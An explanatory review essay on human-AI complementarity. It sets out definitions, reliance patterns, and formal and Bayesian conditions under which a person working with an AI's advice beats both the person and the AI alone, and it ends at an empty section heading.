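# Human-AI complementarity: a property of the system, or of the user's ability and reliance?

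## What complementarity is, and in what sense it could be stable

Human-AI complementarity occurs when a person working with an artificial intelligence (AI) system does a task better than either would alone. The term comes from human-computer interaction, the field that studies how people use computers, and many papers call the same thing synergy. The idea predates the term, and *Addressing the Synergy Gap* (Turchi, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) traces it to Joseph Licklider, who in 1960 described a "man-computer symbiosis" in which computers would add to human intellect. Typical cases today are a radiologist who reads a scan alongside a program's suggested diagnosis, or a valuer who prices a house with a model's estimate in view. In most studies, the AI gives advice and the person makes the final decision.

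Researchers measure complementarity by subtraction:

complementarity = score of person and AI together − the higher of the two scores alone

All three scores must come from the same task and use the same measure. When researchers count errors instead of successes, they subtract the team's error rate from the lower of the two solo error rates. Augmentation is a weaker claim because it requires only that the person do better with AI than alone, even if the AI alone would do better still.

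Suppose a person answers 60% of a set of questions correctly, an AI answers 75%, and the person with the AI's help answers 70%. The person has gained ten points, so there is augmentation. But complementarity is minus five points because the AI alone scores higher, and anyone who cared only about accuracy would do better to leave the questions to the AI. Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration* that many experiments show assisted people beating unassisted ones without checking whether they also beat the AI. Bansal and colleagues (2020) similarly object in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that earlier studies reported that AI explanations improve team accuracy only in settings where the AI alone outperformed the team. A meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) found augmentation but no complementarity on average.

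Complementarity also has a stricter definition. Suppose that, out of 100 questions, the person and the AI both get 45 right, only the AI gets another 30, only the person gets another 15, and both miss 10. The AI by itself scores 75, and someone who always knew which of the two to believe would score 90. The usual definition requires a team to beat 75, but Ferrario (2026), in *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, requires it to beat 90. A team that scores 80 therefore meets the usual definition but not the stricter one. Ferrario proves that choosing between a person's answer and an AI's never yields complementarity in this sense, because a team that only chooses can score at most 90. The experimental literature generally uses the lower threshold, but 90 is still useful because it shows how much there is to gain.

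### What the user brings

A user's prior ability is how well they do the task without AI, measured separately from the assisted work. For example, a driver who grew up in a city is better at finding their way around it than a visitor, and the difference shows when neither uses a satnav.

A reliance pattern is how often a user follows the AI when it is right and how often when it is wrong. Two users can have different patterns but follow the AI equally often overall. For example, if a satnav gives eight good instructions and two bad ones, one driver might follow only the eight good ones, while another follows six good ones and both bad ones. Both drivers follow eight of the ten instructions, but with very different results.

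Overreliance means following the AI when it is wrong, as when a driver follows a satnav onto a closed road. Underreliance means rejecting the AI when it is right, as when a driver ignores a sound detour and sits in traffic. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) traces these terms to work on automation by Parasuraman and Riley (1997) and by Lee and See (2004), who consider reliance appropriate when a person's trust matches what the system can do.

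Discernment is the ability to tell the AI's correct outputs from its incorrect ones. A cook who notices that a chatbot's recipe calls for ten times too much salt shows discernment, at least about that ingredient. Calibration is the match between stated confidence and actual accuracy. Someone who is right eight times in ten when they claim to be 80% sure is well calibrated. A person can have one of these abilities without the other. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who announces a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't distinguish rainy days from dry ones.

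Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, use a related term, metacognitive sensitivity, for the capacity to monitor one's own confidence and the reliability of outside sources. They expect people with this capacity to be more likely to override an AI when they should. They add that successful overriding is a behaviour, and that confidence that tracks accuracy does not guarantee it.

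### Three senses of "stable"

Here, "the system" means the AI, the task and the interface together. Complementarity could be stable across users, so that the gain remains when a different person uses the same system. It could be stable across tasks, so that a person and an AI who complement each other on knee scans also do so on chest scans. Or it could be stable over time, so that the gain lasts as the user learns how the AI behaves and the vendor releases new versions. None of these kinds of stability implies another. For example, a design might help every radiologist in a hospital but stop helping any of them after a software update.

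The usual experiment provides little evidence about whether complementarity is stable over time. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) reviews the design of all 74 studies in the Vaccaro meta-analysis. The typical study ran for a single session, with no practice, a median of 30 trials, and no feedback on whether an answer was correct. Only ten studies had any condition with such feedback, and only three of those examined how people's use of the AI changed from trial to trial. Complementarity was 0.34 standard deviations higher in studies with feedback, though the 95% interval ran from −0.01 to 0.69. No study experimentally varied feedback, so the difference may have other causes. It is still a reason to be wary of treating a result from someone's first half-hour with an AI as a permanent property of the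 pair.

Stability across users raises a problem of arithmetic, because a group average can beat both baselines when no single member does. Baek, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents for Inventory Control*, describe how. Weaker people copy the AI, stronger people ignore it, and nobody does better than the better of the two options that they already had. With an AI that scores 75 and a group split evenly between two levels of ability, the figures could look like this:

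| | Alone | With AI | Bar to beat | Complementarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker half | 60 | 75 | 75 | 0 |
| Stronger half | 80 | 80 | 80 | 0 |
| Group average | 70 | 77.5 | 75 | +2.5 |

The group shows complementarity of 2.5 points, although no individual member shows any. The AI has raised the weaker half of the group to its own level. That may be useful, but it differs from a person and a machine correcting each other's mistakes.

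Baek and colleagues then tried to find out which of the two had happened in their own experiment. In a classroom, 69 participants played a stock-ordering game three times, each time with a different product and a different form of assistance. When players saw a language model's recommendation and reasoning, they averaged 0.534 on a normalised profit scale, against 0.484 for the better of the two baselines. No one played the same game both with and without the model, so the researchers could not observe any individual's gain. Instead, they used the two distributions of scores to calculate the minimum share of players who must have gained. For example, if 70% of people would score at or below some value when given the better of their own result and the AI's, but only 40% do so when working with the AI, then at least 30% must have gained. By this method, at least 60%, 30% and 36% of players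 showed individual-level complementarity in the three games.

That is some evidence against the pure copying explanation, but it is weaker than it looks. The players who counted as "human alone" still had help, because they saw the recommendation of a conventional ordering formula. Each combination of game and assistance had only about 23 players. The method takes the largest gap between two curves, which cannot be negative, so chance alone will push it above zero in samples of that size. The average individual gain was clearly positive in one game and indistinguishable from zero in the other two.

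### The designer's view and the user's view

One view holds that the task, the information available and the relative accuracy of person and AI determine whether complementarity occurs. If so, a designer can engineer it. Hemmer and colleagues provide the clearest basis for this view. They identify two sources of complementarity. Information asymmetry means that one party knows things the other does not, and capability asymmetry means that the two process the same information differently and so make different mistakes. In a house-pricing task, the AI worked from a table of figures, while participants could also see a photograph of the property. In an image-classification task, they compared two AI models whose strengths differed from people's to different degrees. Both asymmetries increased the potential for complementarity and the amount the teams realised. A designer can adjust both by choosing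 who sees what and which errors to train out of the model.

The same reasoning explains disappointing results. In *Who Should I Trust* (2023), Ma and colleagues helped people judge when to trust themselves and when to trust the AI, but the teams beat both baselines by only about 3–4%. The researchers attributed the small gain to how few cases only one party could solve. In the example of the 100 questions, if the person was right and the AI wrong on 2 questions instead of 15, even perfect discernment could add only two points to the AI's 75. People and AI systems may overlap heavily because they use the same information. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) notes that scientists and their AI tools often draw on the same literature and datasets.

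The opposing view is that the same system produces complementarity for some users and not for others. Hemmer and colleagues' own literature review supplies much of the material for this view. People misjudge their ability relative to the AI's, some are biased against it, and others begin to copy its advice even when it is wrong. Turchi and colleagues add differences in domain knowledge, working memory, risk tolerance and readiness to trust. If people differ enough in these respects, two users of the same interface who each score 60% alone could score 80% and 70% with an AI that scores 75% alone. A certificate that the system "achieves complementarity" would then be wrong for the second user.

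The two sides disagree about how much users still differ once a good design is in place, and about who should get credit for reducing those differences. A designer can argue that training and selecting users are part of the design. The other side can reply that if a gain depends on training and selection, at least part of the credit belongs to the people trained and selected.

Most authors take a position somewhere in between. Hemmer and colleagues look for design choices that could promote complementarity, and treat users' failure to rely appropriately on AI as a main reason why the potential goes unrealised. For Campagner and colleagues, complementarity lies in how disagreements between person and AI are resolved, which depends on the interface and the user's judgement. They also show by simple accounting that accuracy alone cannot settle the matter. Turchi and colleagues object to treating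 the combination of people and AI as purely an engineering problem. They list six elements that shape it, including the social setting, the people involved, the AI's capabilities and the interaction. The list, drawn from workshop discussions and a reading of the literature, gives no weights, so it doesn't show how much the user matters.

### Complementarity as evidence

Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026) ask what a finding of complementarity is good for in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*. They start from a yes-or-no definition, under which an interaction achieves complementarity if the team's error is strictly lower than both the person's and the AI's. The result applies to one task, one dataset and one protocol, meaning the rules by which the person consults the AI and reaches a final answer. The definition doesn't guarantee the same result on another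 dataset, so any claim of stability needs further evidence.

They raise four objections to using this verdict as the gold standard for work with AI:

- It lacks a theory. Asymmetries of information and capability describe how the parties differ, but leave open how two judgements get compared and merged into one.
- Nobody can compute it without the correct answers, so it arrives after the fact. A doctor with a patient in the room cannot consult it. It also comes with no account of how well it should survive new data or a user who learns.
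- It is purely relative. A person at 30% and an AI at 35% who reach 40% together have achieved complementarity and are still wrong most of the time. A good overall figure can also conceal failures on particular groups of patients or defendants.
- It is blind to size and cost. A sliver of extra accuracy bought with hours of deliberation counts the same as a large and effortless gain.

Not all of these objections are specific to complementarity. Measuring accuracy always requires knowing the correct answers, as Ferrario and colleagues acknowledge, and people still measure it. The objections about relative performance and cost are more serious, because they describe cases in which an institution could achieve complementarity and end up worse off.

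They propose instead to treat complementarity as one piece of evidence that a way of working is reliable. Their framework, computational reliabilism, holds that a person is justified in accepting the output of a computational process if the process is reliable for the task. Evidence of reliability comes from technical performance, fit with the scientific standards of the field, and the institutions around the process, such as training, monitoring and control of updates. A record of complementarity is evidence of technical performance. Complementarity is not necessary for reliability, because no team can beat an AI that never errs, yet a person who defers to that AI is still part of a reliable process. It is also not sufficient, because a poor AI and an untrained user can occasionally do better together than either does alone.

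For the problem of cost they suggest a net gain:

net gain = gain over the better member − λ × cost

Here λ is the smallest improvement that an institution will accept per unit of cost. Suppose a gain of 5 percentage points requires 20 extra staff-hours. A clinic that requires at least 0.2 points per hour has a net gain of 1 point and should carry on, while one that requires 0.5 has a net loss of 5 points. Because the outcome depends on λ, Ferrario and colleagues want institutions to publish its value and their reasons for choosing it, as part of a reporting checklist that also covers the protocol, the stability of the gain and the handling of updates. They advise regulators against making complementarity a compliance target. In one illustration, a forensic examiner and a voice-recognition tool nearly always agree, so further consultation adds little accuracy and a lot of paperwork for the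 court. The illustrations are invented, and the paper reports no data.

Their account also takes a position on users, mostly in passing. They treat the interaction as a process that different qualified people can carry out with the same task, protocol and AI, and they attribute reliability to that process. The checklist covers the user's competence through items on who may use the system and what training they have had. It also includes performance by subgroup, but has no separate item for individual users' results. That is reasonable if qualified users gain by similar amounts. If they do not, a hospital's pooled record of complementarity gives a patient rather little reason to trust their own doctor's AI-assisted diagnosis.

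## Formal conditions on accuracy and reliance

For a yes-or-no task, a short calculation shows how a user's prior ability and reliance pattern combine. When a person and an AI disagree on such a task, exactly one of them is right. Suppose also that the person keeps their own answer whenever the AI agrees with it. The team's score then depends on how many cases both get right and on four other quantities:

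- qA, the share of all cases that only the AI gets right
- qH, the share that only the person gets right
- f, how often the person follows the AI when it alone is right
- o, how often the person follows the AI when it alone is wrong

Team score = share both get right + qA × f + qH × (1 − o)

The AI alone scores the share both get right plus qA, and the person alone scores that share plus qH. Subtracting each from the team's score gives two conditions:

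- The team beats the AI if qH × (1 − o) > qA × (1 − f). The person must correct more of the AI's errors than they introduce by rejecting good advice.
- The team beats the person if qA × f > qH × o. The person must gain more from good advice than they lose to bad advice.

Complementarity requires both. In the earlier example of 100 questions, with an AI at 75% and a user at 60%, the errors were independent, so that knowing whether one was right told you nothing about the other. Only the AI was right on 30% of cases and only the user on 15%. If an 85% user's errors are also independent of the AI's, both are right on 63.75% of cases, only the AI on 11.25% and only the user on 21.25%. Three reliance patterns then give these scores:

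| Reliance pattern | 60% user with AI (bar to beat: 75%) | 85% user with AI (bar to beat: 85%) |
|---|---|---|
| f = 0.8, o = 0.5 | 76.5% | 83.4% |
| f = 0.7, o = 0.2 | 78.0% | 88.6% |
| f = 0.7, o = 0.5 | 73.5% | 82.3% |

In the top row, both users rely on the AI in the same way, but only the weaker user achieves complementarity. The stronger user would do better working without the AI, because they have fewer errors for it to correct and more right answers to lose. In the 60% column, ability is fixed, and the reliance pattern determines whether the team beats the AI. So neither a test of users' ability nor a measurement of their reliance is enough on its own to predict complementarity.

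Complementarity always requires discernment, meaning that f must be greater than o. If a user follows the AI equally often whether it is right or wrong, so that f and o both equal some rate r, the team's score is r × (AI's score) + (1 − r) × (person's score), a weighted average that cannot exceed the higher of the two scores. The necessary gap between f and o depends on the user's ability. The main risk for the 60% user is rejecting good advice, while for the 85% user it is accepting bad advice. With f at 0.8, the 60% user beats both baselines if o is below 0.6, but the 85% user needs o below about 0.42. With f at 0.5, the 60% user cannot beat the AI even if o is 0, but the 85% user can still gain if o is below about 0.26.

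### When errors coincide

Independent errors are a generous assumption, because a blurred scan is hard for a doctor and a program alike. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, give the formula for the share of cases that both get wrong:

share both get wrong = eH × eA + ρ × √(eH(1 − eH) × eA(1 − eA))

Here eH and eA are the two error rates, and ρ is the correlation between the errors. If ρ is 0.3 instead of zero, the share of cases that the 60% user and the AI both get wrong rises from 10% to 16.4%, and the share that only the user gets right falls from 15% to 8.6%. For this user, the first two reliance patterns in the table now give 74.6% and 74.8%, both just short of the AI's 75%. The 85% user with the second pattern still gains, reaching 86.3%. The formula follows from the definition of correlation. The paper's main theorem, which sets a maximum correlation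 for complementarity, is harder to rely on. In its approximate formula, the maximum rises with accuracy, but according to the accompanying explanation, near-perfect partners need almost uncorrelated errors.

Current models' errors may not differ enough from people's by default. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) derives conditions on error correlation and finds that current models do not meet them on a range of real-world forecasting benchmarks without intervention. Prompts designed to make a model's errors opposite to people's had limited success. When the user and the model share information, the user may also count the same evidence twice. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) and *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) formally model this mistake, known as correlation neglect.

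### More adherence without more discernment

Accuracy can rise simply because people follow the AI more often. In *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) explain this by separating the quantity of reliance from its quality. They measure quantity by adherence, the share of all cases in which the final decision matches the AI's recommendation. They assume a yes-or-no task, an AI that is right more than half the time, and a user who sees the recommendation together with the case.

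Suppose the AI is right 75% of the time and the user cannot tell its correct recommendations from its incorrect ones. The user then has a 75% chance of being right when they adhere to a recommendation and a 25% chance when they override it by giving the opposite answer. At 60% adherence their expected accuracy is 0.6 × 75% + 0.4 × 25% = 55%, and at 90% adherence it is 70%. They gain these 15 points without learning anything about when the AI fails. Their expected accuracy reaches its maximum of 75% only if they always adhere.

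Opposite kinds of behaviour can also produce the same final accuracy. In one of the paper's hypothetical examples, an AI is right 70% of the time, and users who adhere to a random half of its recommendations are right 50% of the time. One type of explanation lowers adherence to 30% and raises accuracy to 60%, because users adhere only to correct recommendations. Another raises adherence to 90% and also gives 60% accuracy, but users override only correct recommendations. The two explanations would appear equally effective in an experiment that reported only accuracy.

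To beat the AI, a user must make more correct overrides than wrong ones. This is the first condition above, and it limits how often a user can override. An AI that is right 90% of the time makes only 10 errors in 100 cases. If the user overrides it more than 20 times in those cases, more than half of the overrides must be wrong. The user therefore needs adherence above 80% to have any chance of beating this AI, compared with 50% for an AI that is right 75% of the time. People who don't know how accurate the AI is may easily override it too often.

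In a short test, a user can beat the AI by luck. Schoeffer and colleagues calculate that a user who follows 7 of 10 recommendations, chosen at random, has an 18.3% chance of beating the AI when 7 of the 10 are correct. A longer test doesn't necessarily remove this problem. If an AI gets 21 of 30 trials right, a user who overrides it on three trials at random still has about a 21% chance of beating it. A good score in one session is therefore weak evidence that a particular person complements the AI.

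Schoeffer and colleagues applied their framework to an experiment by Liu and colleagues (2021) in which the AI was right 67.4% of the time. They found that participants overrode about 14% of its recommendations, correctly in 4.1% of all cases and wrongly in 10.0%. Random overriding at the same rate would have been correct in about 4.6% of all cases, so participants did no better than chance at choosing which recommendations to override.

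The framework has a significant gap because it defines complementarity as beating the AI alone and ignores the person's own score. It would count the 85% user who drops to 83.4% with the AI as a success. Adherence also includes cases where the person would have given the AI's answer anyway. If errors are independent, the 85% user would match the 75% AI in 67.5% of cases without seeing its answers.

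### Separating two kinds of loss

In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) address both problems. They count reliance only in cases where the person's own answer differs from the AI's, and they compare the human-AI team's score with two reference scores. The baseline is the score from always following the better member. The benchmark is the score of an ideal decision-maker who sees the case and both answers, knows how these relate to the truth, and chooses the answer more likely to be right. The difference between the two reference scores is the most that choosing well could add.

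They then divide the shortfall from the benchmark into two parts by imagining an ideal decision-maker who must follow the AI as often as the real user does but can choose the best cases for doing so. Reliance loss is the gap between the benchmark and this decision-maker's score, and it results from following the AI too often or too rarely overall. Discrimination loss is the gap between this decision-maker's score and the user's actual score, and it results from following the AI in the wrong cases. They express both losses as fractions of the distance between the baseline and the benchmark.

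The 60% user and the 75% AI disagree in 45% of cases. For simplicity, the benchmark here is the perfect chooser's score of 90, which makes the available gain 15 points. With f at 0.8 and o at 0.5, the user follows the AI in 70% of disagreements, close to the ideal 67%. The constrained ideal scores 88.5 and the user scores 76.5, so reliance loss is 10% of the available gain and discrimination loss is 80%. With f at 0.7 and o at 0.2, the user follows the AI in only 53% of disagreements. The constrained ideal scores 84 and the user scores 78, so each loss is 40% of that gain.

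The second pattern gives the higher score but the larger reliance loss. The user in that pattern should follow the AI more often, whereas the first user would gain little from trusting it more or less overall and needs help recognising which cases it gets wrong.

Guo and colleagues used the method to reanalyse three published experiments. In a hotel-review task, where participants had to spot fake reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal chooser would have gained little from their answers, so the experiment was very unlikely to show complementarity however well participants behaved. On the law-school admission questions that Bansal and colleagues used, participants beat both baselines but captured only a small part of the available gain. They followed the AI somewhat too often, but nearly all their loss came from following it in the wrong cases. In the third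 experiment, where participants predicted whether defendants would be rearrested, those who answered before seeing the AI's advice had a lower reliance loss but a slightly higher discrimination loss.

The size of these losses depends on the benchmark, which is difficult to estimate. If every review or defendant is different, researchers have no repeated cases from which to learn how often the AI is right in a given situation. In their main estimates, Guo and colleagues treat the observed outcomes as if they were the true probabilities, which gives the ideal decision-maker more foresight than anyone could have and probably exaggerates discrimination loss. They report that their conclusions also hold when they group similar cases, which gives a lower bound on the benchmark. The method also assumes that researchers know what each person would have answered alone and that the final decision is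 either that answer or the AI's. It cannot show whether a user who chose badly misjudged the AI or themselves.

### Limits that apply to any user

Some conditions concern the task and the pair's abilities, so no pattern of reliance can overcome them. In *Human-Algorithm Collaboration*, Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi (2022) divide a task into types of case and compare the person's average loss (a measure of error) on each type with the algorithm's. They assume that the combined loss on a type of case depends only on the two separate losses and always lies between them. Because it lies between them, the combined loss is a weighted average of the two, and the weight describes how much the person's own judgement counts.

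Under these assumptions complementarity is impossible if one member is at least as good on every type of case, or if neither member's loss varies between types. Each member must be better somewhere. Even that is not sufficient, as three of their examples show. In each, half the cases are of type 1 and half of type 2, and the average loss is 0.75 for the person and 0.50 for the algorithm:

| Example | Person's loss (types 1, 2) | Algorithm's loss (types 1, 2) | Weight on person (types 1, 2) | Combined average loss |
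|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00, 0.50 | 0.35, 0.65 | 0.90, 0.10 | 0.79 |
| 2 | 1.00, 0.50 | 0.35, 0.65 | 0.25, 0.75 | 0.53 |
| 3 | 1.15, 0.35 | 0.20, 0.80 | 0.25, 0.75 | 0.45 |

Only example 3 shows complementarity. Examples 1 and 2 have the same abilities, but the combination does worse than either member in example 1 and nearly matches the algorithm in example 2 because the weighting is better. Example 3 keeps the weighting of example 2 and achieves complementarity because the members' strengths differ more sharply.

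Donahue and colleagues also prove that whenever complementarity occurs, at least one group of cases has a higher loss than with the person alone. In example 3, the loss on type 2 rises from 0.35 to 0.46. If the types correspond to groups of patients, one group is worse off even though the average improves.

The assumption that the combined loss lies between the user's loss and the AI's loss rules out a user who reads the AI's answer and thinks of a better one. The team can still have a lower average loss than either the user or the AI alone, because the bound applies within each type. Under Ferrario's stricter definition, such a gain would not count.

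Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, examine how much a person and a program can differ in accuracy and still complement each other. They asked 145 people to sort distorted photographs into 16 categories and rate their confidence as low, medium or high. Five image-recognition programs, each trained to several levels on the distorted images, did the same task. A statistical model then combined pairs of answers, using the confidence ratings and estimates of typical errors. The correlation between a person's underlying scores and a program's was about 0.4, compared with about 0.7 for two people and 0.65 to 0.75 for two programs.

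The person and program had to perform at fairly similar levels for complementarity to occur, and less correlated scores widened the permissible gap. But the researchers used an unusual definition, which required the mixed pair to beat a pair of people and a pair of programs. Their model shows how much this matters. If both members' scores are equally noisy, the strength of the combined signal is

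r² = (aH² + aM² − 2ρ × aH × aM) / (1 − ρ²)

where aH and aM measure how clearly the person's and the machine's scores separate right labels from wrong ones, and ρ is the correlation between their scores. With the estimated correlations, the weaker member's signal must be roughly 70–80% as strong as the stronger member's for the mixed pair to win. If the person's and program's scores were uncorrelated, 40–50% would be enough.

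However, if the mixed pair only has to beat its better member, the same formula predicts a gain for almost any difference in accuracy, because an ideal combiner that knows the correlation can extract some information even from a weak source. The gain may be tiny. The narrow band that Steyvers and colleagues report therefore shows that when a person and an AI differ greatly in accuracy, a second person or a second program would often be the better partner. It does not rule out that the two can complement each other in the usual sense.

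The results also do not show what an ordinary user would achieve. A computer combined the human and AI judgments after training on cases with known answers. The model used one set of parameters for everyone because the researchers had too few observations of each person to estimate individual differences.

An obvious way to achieve that kind of combination is to have both parties report calibrated probabilities and follow a fixed rule, such as going with whoever is more confident. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* lists calibration as the first of two key conditions for complementarity. But Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, prove that calibration alone guarantees very little. Any fixed rule that turns two or more calibrated probabilities into a yes or a no, and is never less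 accurate than the *least* accurate party, must essentially always defer to the same party. The only real exception is when another party is completely certain.

An example built along the lines of their proof shows what goes wrong. A doctor and an AI assess 16 patients:

- Twelve are ill. The doctor gives each an 80% chance of illness and the AI gives 100%.
- Three are healthy. The doctor gives each 80% and the AI gives 25%.
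- One is ill. The doctor gives 100% and the AI gives 25%.

The doctor and the AI are both perfectly calibrated. Of the 15 patients to whom the doctor gives 80%, 12 are ill, and of the four to whom the AI gives 25%, one is ill. The three healthy patients get 80% from the doctor and 25% from the AI. The rule follows whichever probability is further from 50%, so it follows the doctor and is wrong about all three. Averaging the two probabilities gives 52.5% and the same wrong answer. If we add 16 more patients for whom the doctor and the AI swap roles, the rule makes six errors over all 32, while the doctor and the AI make only four each. The doctor's 80% is accurate on average, but not for the patients to whom the AI gives 25%.

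Peng and colleagues' worst-case result shows that every such rule fails somewhere, but leaves open how often the failures would arise in practice. The theorem covers yes-or-no decisions scored by accuracy, and rules that use only the probabilities. Under squared error, averaging never does worse than the worst member. The theorem does not rule out discernment, because a doctor who examines the patient again is not following a fixed rule. But it means that a standing instruction such as "accept the AI's answer when it is at least 90% sure" may work on one ward and fail on another, even if the doctors and the AI are well calibrated.

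Peng and colleagues identify two ways to obtain a guarantee. The first is for the members' predictions to be independent, which nobody can ensure when a person and an AI look at the same case. The second is to collect data on how the person's predictions, the AI's predictions and the true outcomes occur together. A hospital could use such data to learn when to defer to the AI, but a rule learned from one doctor's cases might not suit a colleague who makes different mistakes.

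## Bayesian models of weighing advice and learning its quality

Averaging two probabilities, or following the more confident party, can fail because neither rule considers whether the person and the AI rely on the same evidence. Bayesian models do consider it. They start with a person's opinion before some evidence arrives (the prior) and calculate what the person should believe afterwards (the posterior). The calculation is simplest in odds:

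posterior odds = prior odds × strength of the evidence

The strength of a test result is how many times as common it is among people with a disease as among people without it. Suppose a doctor thinks a patient has a 50% chance of having the disease, so the prior odds are 1 to 1. A blood test then gives a result that is four times as common among people with the disease. This multiplies the odds by four, to 4 to 1, a probability of 80%. If an AI also reports a suspicious scan, with the same strength and with errors unrelated to the blood test's, the doctor should multiply by four again. The odds become 16 to 1, or about 94%.

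But suppose the AI has no scan and bases its advice on the same blood test. The advice adds no evidence, so the right answer is still 80%. A doctor who multiplies the odds by four anyway counts the test twice and arrives at 94%, a mistake called correlation neglect. Out of 100 patients like this one, the doctor expects about 6 to be healthy, but 20 are.

Double counting does no harm if the doctor would treat the patient at either probability, but it can cause harm when other evidence points the other way. If a physical examination favours health by 6 to 1, the correct odds of disease are 4 to 6, a probability of 40%. The doctor who counted the blood test twice has odds of 16 to 6, or 73%, and may treat a patient who is probably healthy.

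The error can be much larger for rare diseases. In *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration*, Saurabh Amin and colleagues describe a disease that affects one person in a thousand. A doctor and an AI each flag 70% of ill people and 1% of healthy ones. One flag raises the probability of disease to only 6.5%, because healthy people so outnumber ill ones that most flags are false. Two flags from separate evidence raise it to 83.1%, so the doctor and the AI could each be nearly useless alone for deciding on treatment and still be valuable together. But if the AI only repeats the doctor's evidence, the probability stays at 6.5%, and a doctor who counts the two flags as separate evidence overstates it almost thirteenfold.

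### What the AI adds to what the user knows

Amin and colleagues define the value of information as how much it would reduce a decision-maker's expected loss if they used it perfectly. The marginal value of an AI is the value of its information and the person's combined, minus the value of the person's information alone. An AI that reads the same X-ray as a radiologist may have a high value for a novice but almost no marginal value for the radiologist. A higher benchmark score therefore doesn't necessarily make an AI a better assistant, since the improvement may reflect more skill with evidence the user already has.

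People also use advice imperfectly, and the resulting loss is the behavioural penalty:

gain over working alone = marginal value of the AI − behavioural penalty

The equation holds for squared error and related measures, but not for the percentage of right answers. In the blood-test example, a doctor who reports 80% has an expected squared error of 0.16, and one who reports 94% has 0.18. The marginal value is zero because the AI added no evidence, and the penalty is the squared difference between the two probabilities, about 0.02. The gain in this equation is augmentation, which may fall short of complementarity.

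To find out when complementarity occurs, Amin and colleagues imagine a person and an AI estimating a quantity from many small, equally informative cues, each with its own independent error. Each averages the cues available to them, and some cues are available to both. More cues mean greater precision, defined as one divided by the variance of the error. The overlap coefficient is the share of the AI's cues that the person also has. If the AI uses 100 cues and the person has 67 of them, overlap is 67%.

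The user in this model knows how precise both parties are but treats their estimates as independent. Let P be the precision of the prior, H the person's, A the AI's, k the overlap, and T = P + H + A. The expected squared errors are:

- person alone: 1 / (P + H)
- AI alone: 1 / (P + A)
- person with AI: 1 / T + 2kA / T²

With no overlap, the last term vanishes and the user makes no mistake. As overlap rises, the AI supplies less that is new and the user counts more evidence twice. For advice to help the user at all, A must exceed (P + H)(2k − 1). For the AI alone to beat the assisted user, A must exceed

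[H − 2kP + √((H − 2kP)² + 8kH(P + H))] / 4k

Complementarity occurs between these two thresholds. In the table, the prior and the person each have a precision of 1, and the three overlap values are those that Amin and colleagues plot. The middle columns describe an AI exactly as precise as the person and give each amount as a percentage of the person's error when working alone.

| Overlap | Marginal value | Behavioural penalty | Net gain | AI precision that gives complementarity |
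|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 15.9% | 2.6% | +13.3% | Below 1.55 |
| 67% | 9.0% | 5.4% | +3.6% | 0.68 to 1.10 |
| 85% | 3.9% | 8.3% | −4.4% | None |

At 45% overlap, even a weak AI helps, and the assisted person does best until the AI's precision reaches 1.55. After that, the AI does better alone. At 67%, an AI with a precision below 0.68 makes the person worse, which Amin and colleagues call impairment. Above that, there is a narrow range of precision with complementarity, and beyond that range automation is the best choice. At 85%, the person should work alone until the AI becomes more precise than they are, then leave the task to the AI. With these precisions, complementarity is impossible once overlap reaches 75%.

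### Whether overlap belongs to the domain

Amin and colleagues argue that overlap is a fairly stable feature of a domain, which would favour the designer's view of complementarity. In their model, an AI improves by drawing more cues at random from a large pool. If doctors already know 60% of the pool, they will also know about 60% of the cues a better AI draws. A hospital could then estimate overlap once and use the estimate for several generations of models. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that the estimate would no longer hold if the AI gained access to a new kind of data, such as data from a new sensor, or if doctors changed what they paid attention to.

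However, the overlap coefficient depends on what a particular person knows. Their analysis holds the person fixed and varies the AI. If we hold the AI fixed at a precision of 1 and vary the person instead, the same formulas give very different results (lower errors are better):

| User | User's precision | Share of AI's cues already known | Error alone | Error of AI alone | Error with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
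| Trainee | 0.5 | 33% | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Experienced doctor | 1 | 67% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| Specialist | 2 | 90% | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.36 |

The trainee improves greatly but doesn't quite match the AI. The experienced doctor beats both baselines, and the specialist would do better to ignore the AI. All three make the same mistake with the same system. The numbers are invented but not extreme, and they show that a single overlap figure for radiology or house-pricing would hide these differences between users.

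The penalty also comes from the user, because a user who allowed correctly for shared evidence could always gain something from AI advice that contained any new information, and would never do worse than the AI alone. Amin and colleagues conclude that automation is "ultimately unavoidable" if AI improves while people keep using it in the same way. Training users to recognise shared evidence would delay this, as would an interface that separated what is new in the AI's advice from what the user already knows. Amin and colleagues also recommend training AI systems to predict what people miss.

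"Unavoidable" is too strong, even within the paper's model, because an AI cannot improve further once it has used every cue it can obtain. Suppose overlap is 25% and the user's precision is 1, half of it from bedside observations that the AI cannot obtain. If all the cues available to the AI have a combined precision of 2, the AI never reaches the automation threshold of 2.56. At its best, the AI alone has an error of 0.33, while the user with its help has an error of 0.31. Automation always wins eventually only if the AI can obtain everything the user knows. The forecast therefore depends on how much of a doctor's or a valuer's knowledge will stay out of the data. The paper measures neither this nor overlap. For correlation neglect, it cites earlier experiments, including one with radiologists.

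### Learning how accurate the AI is

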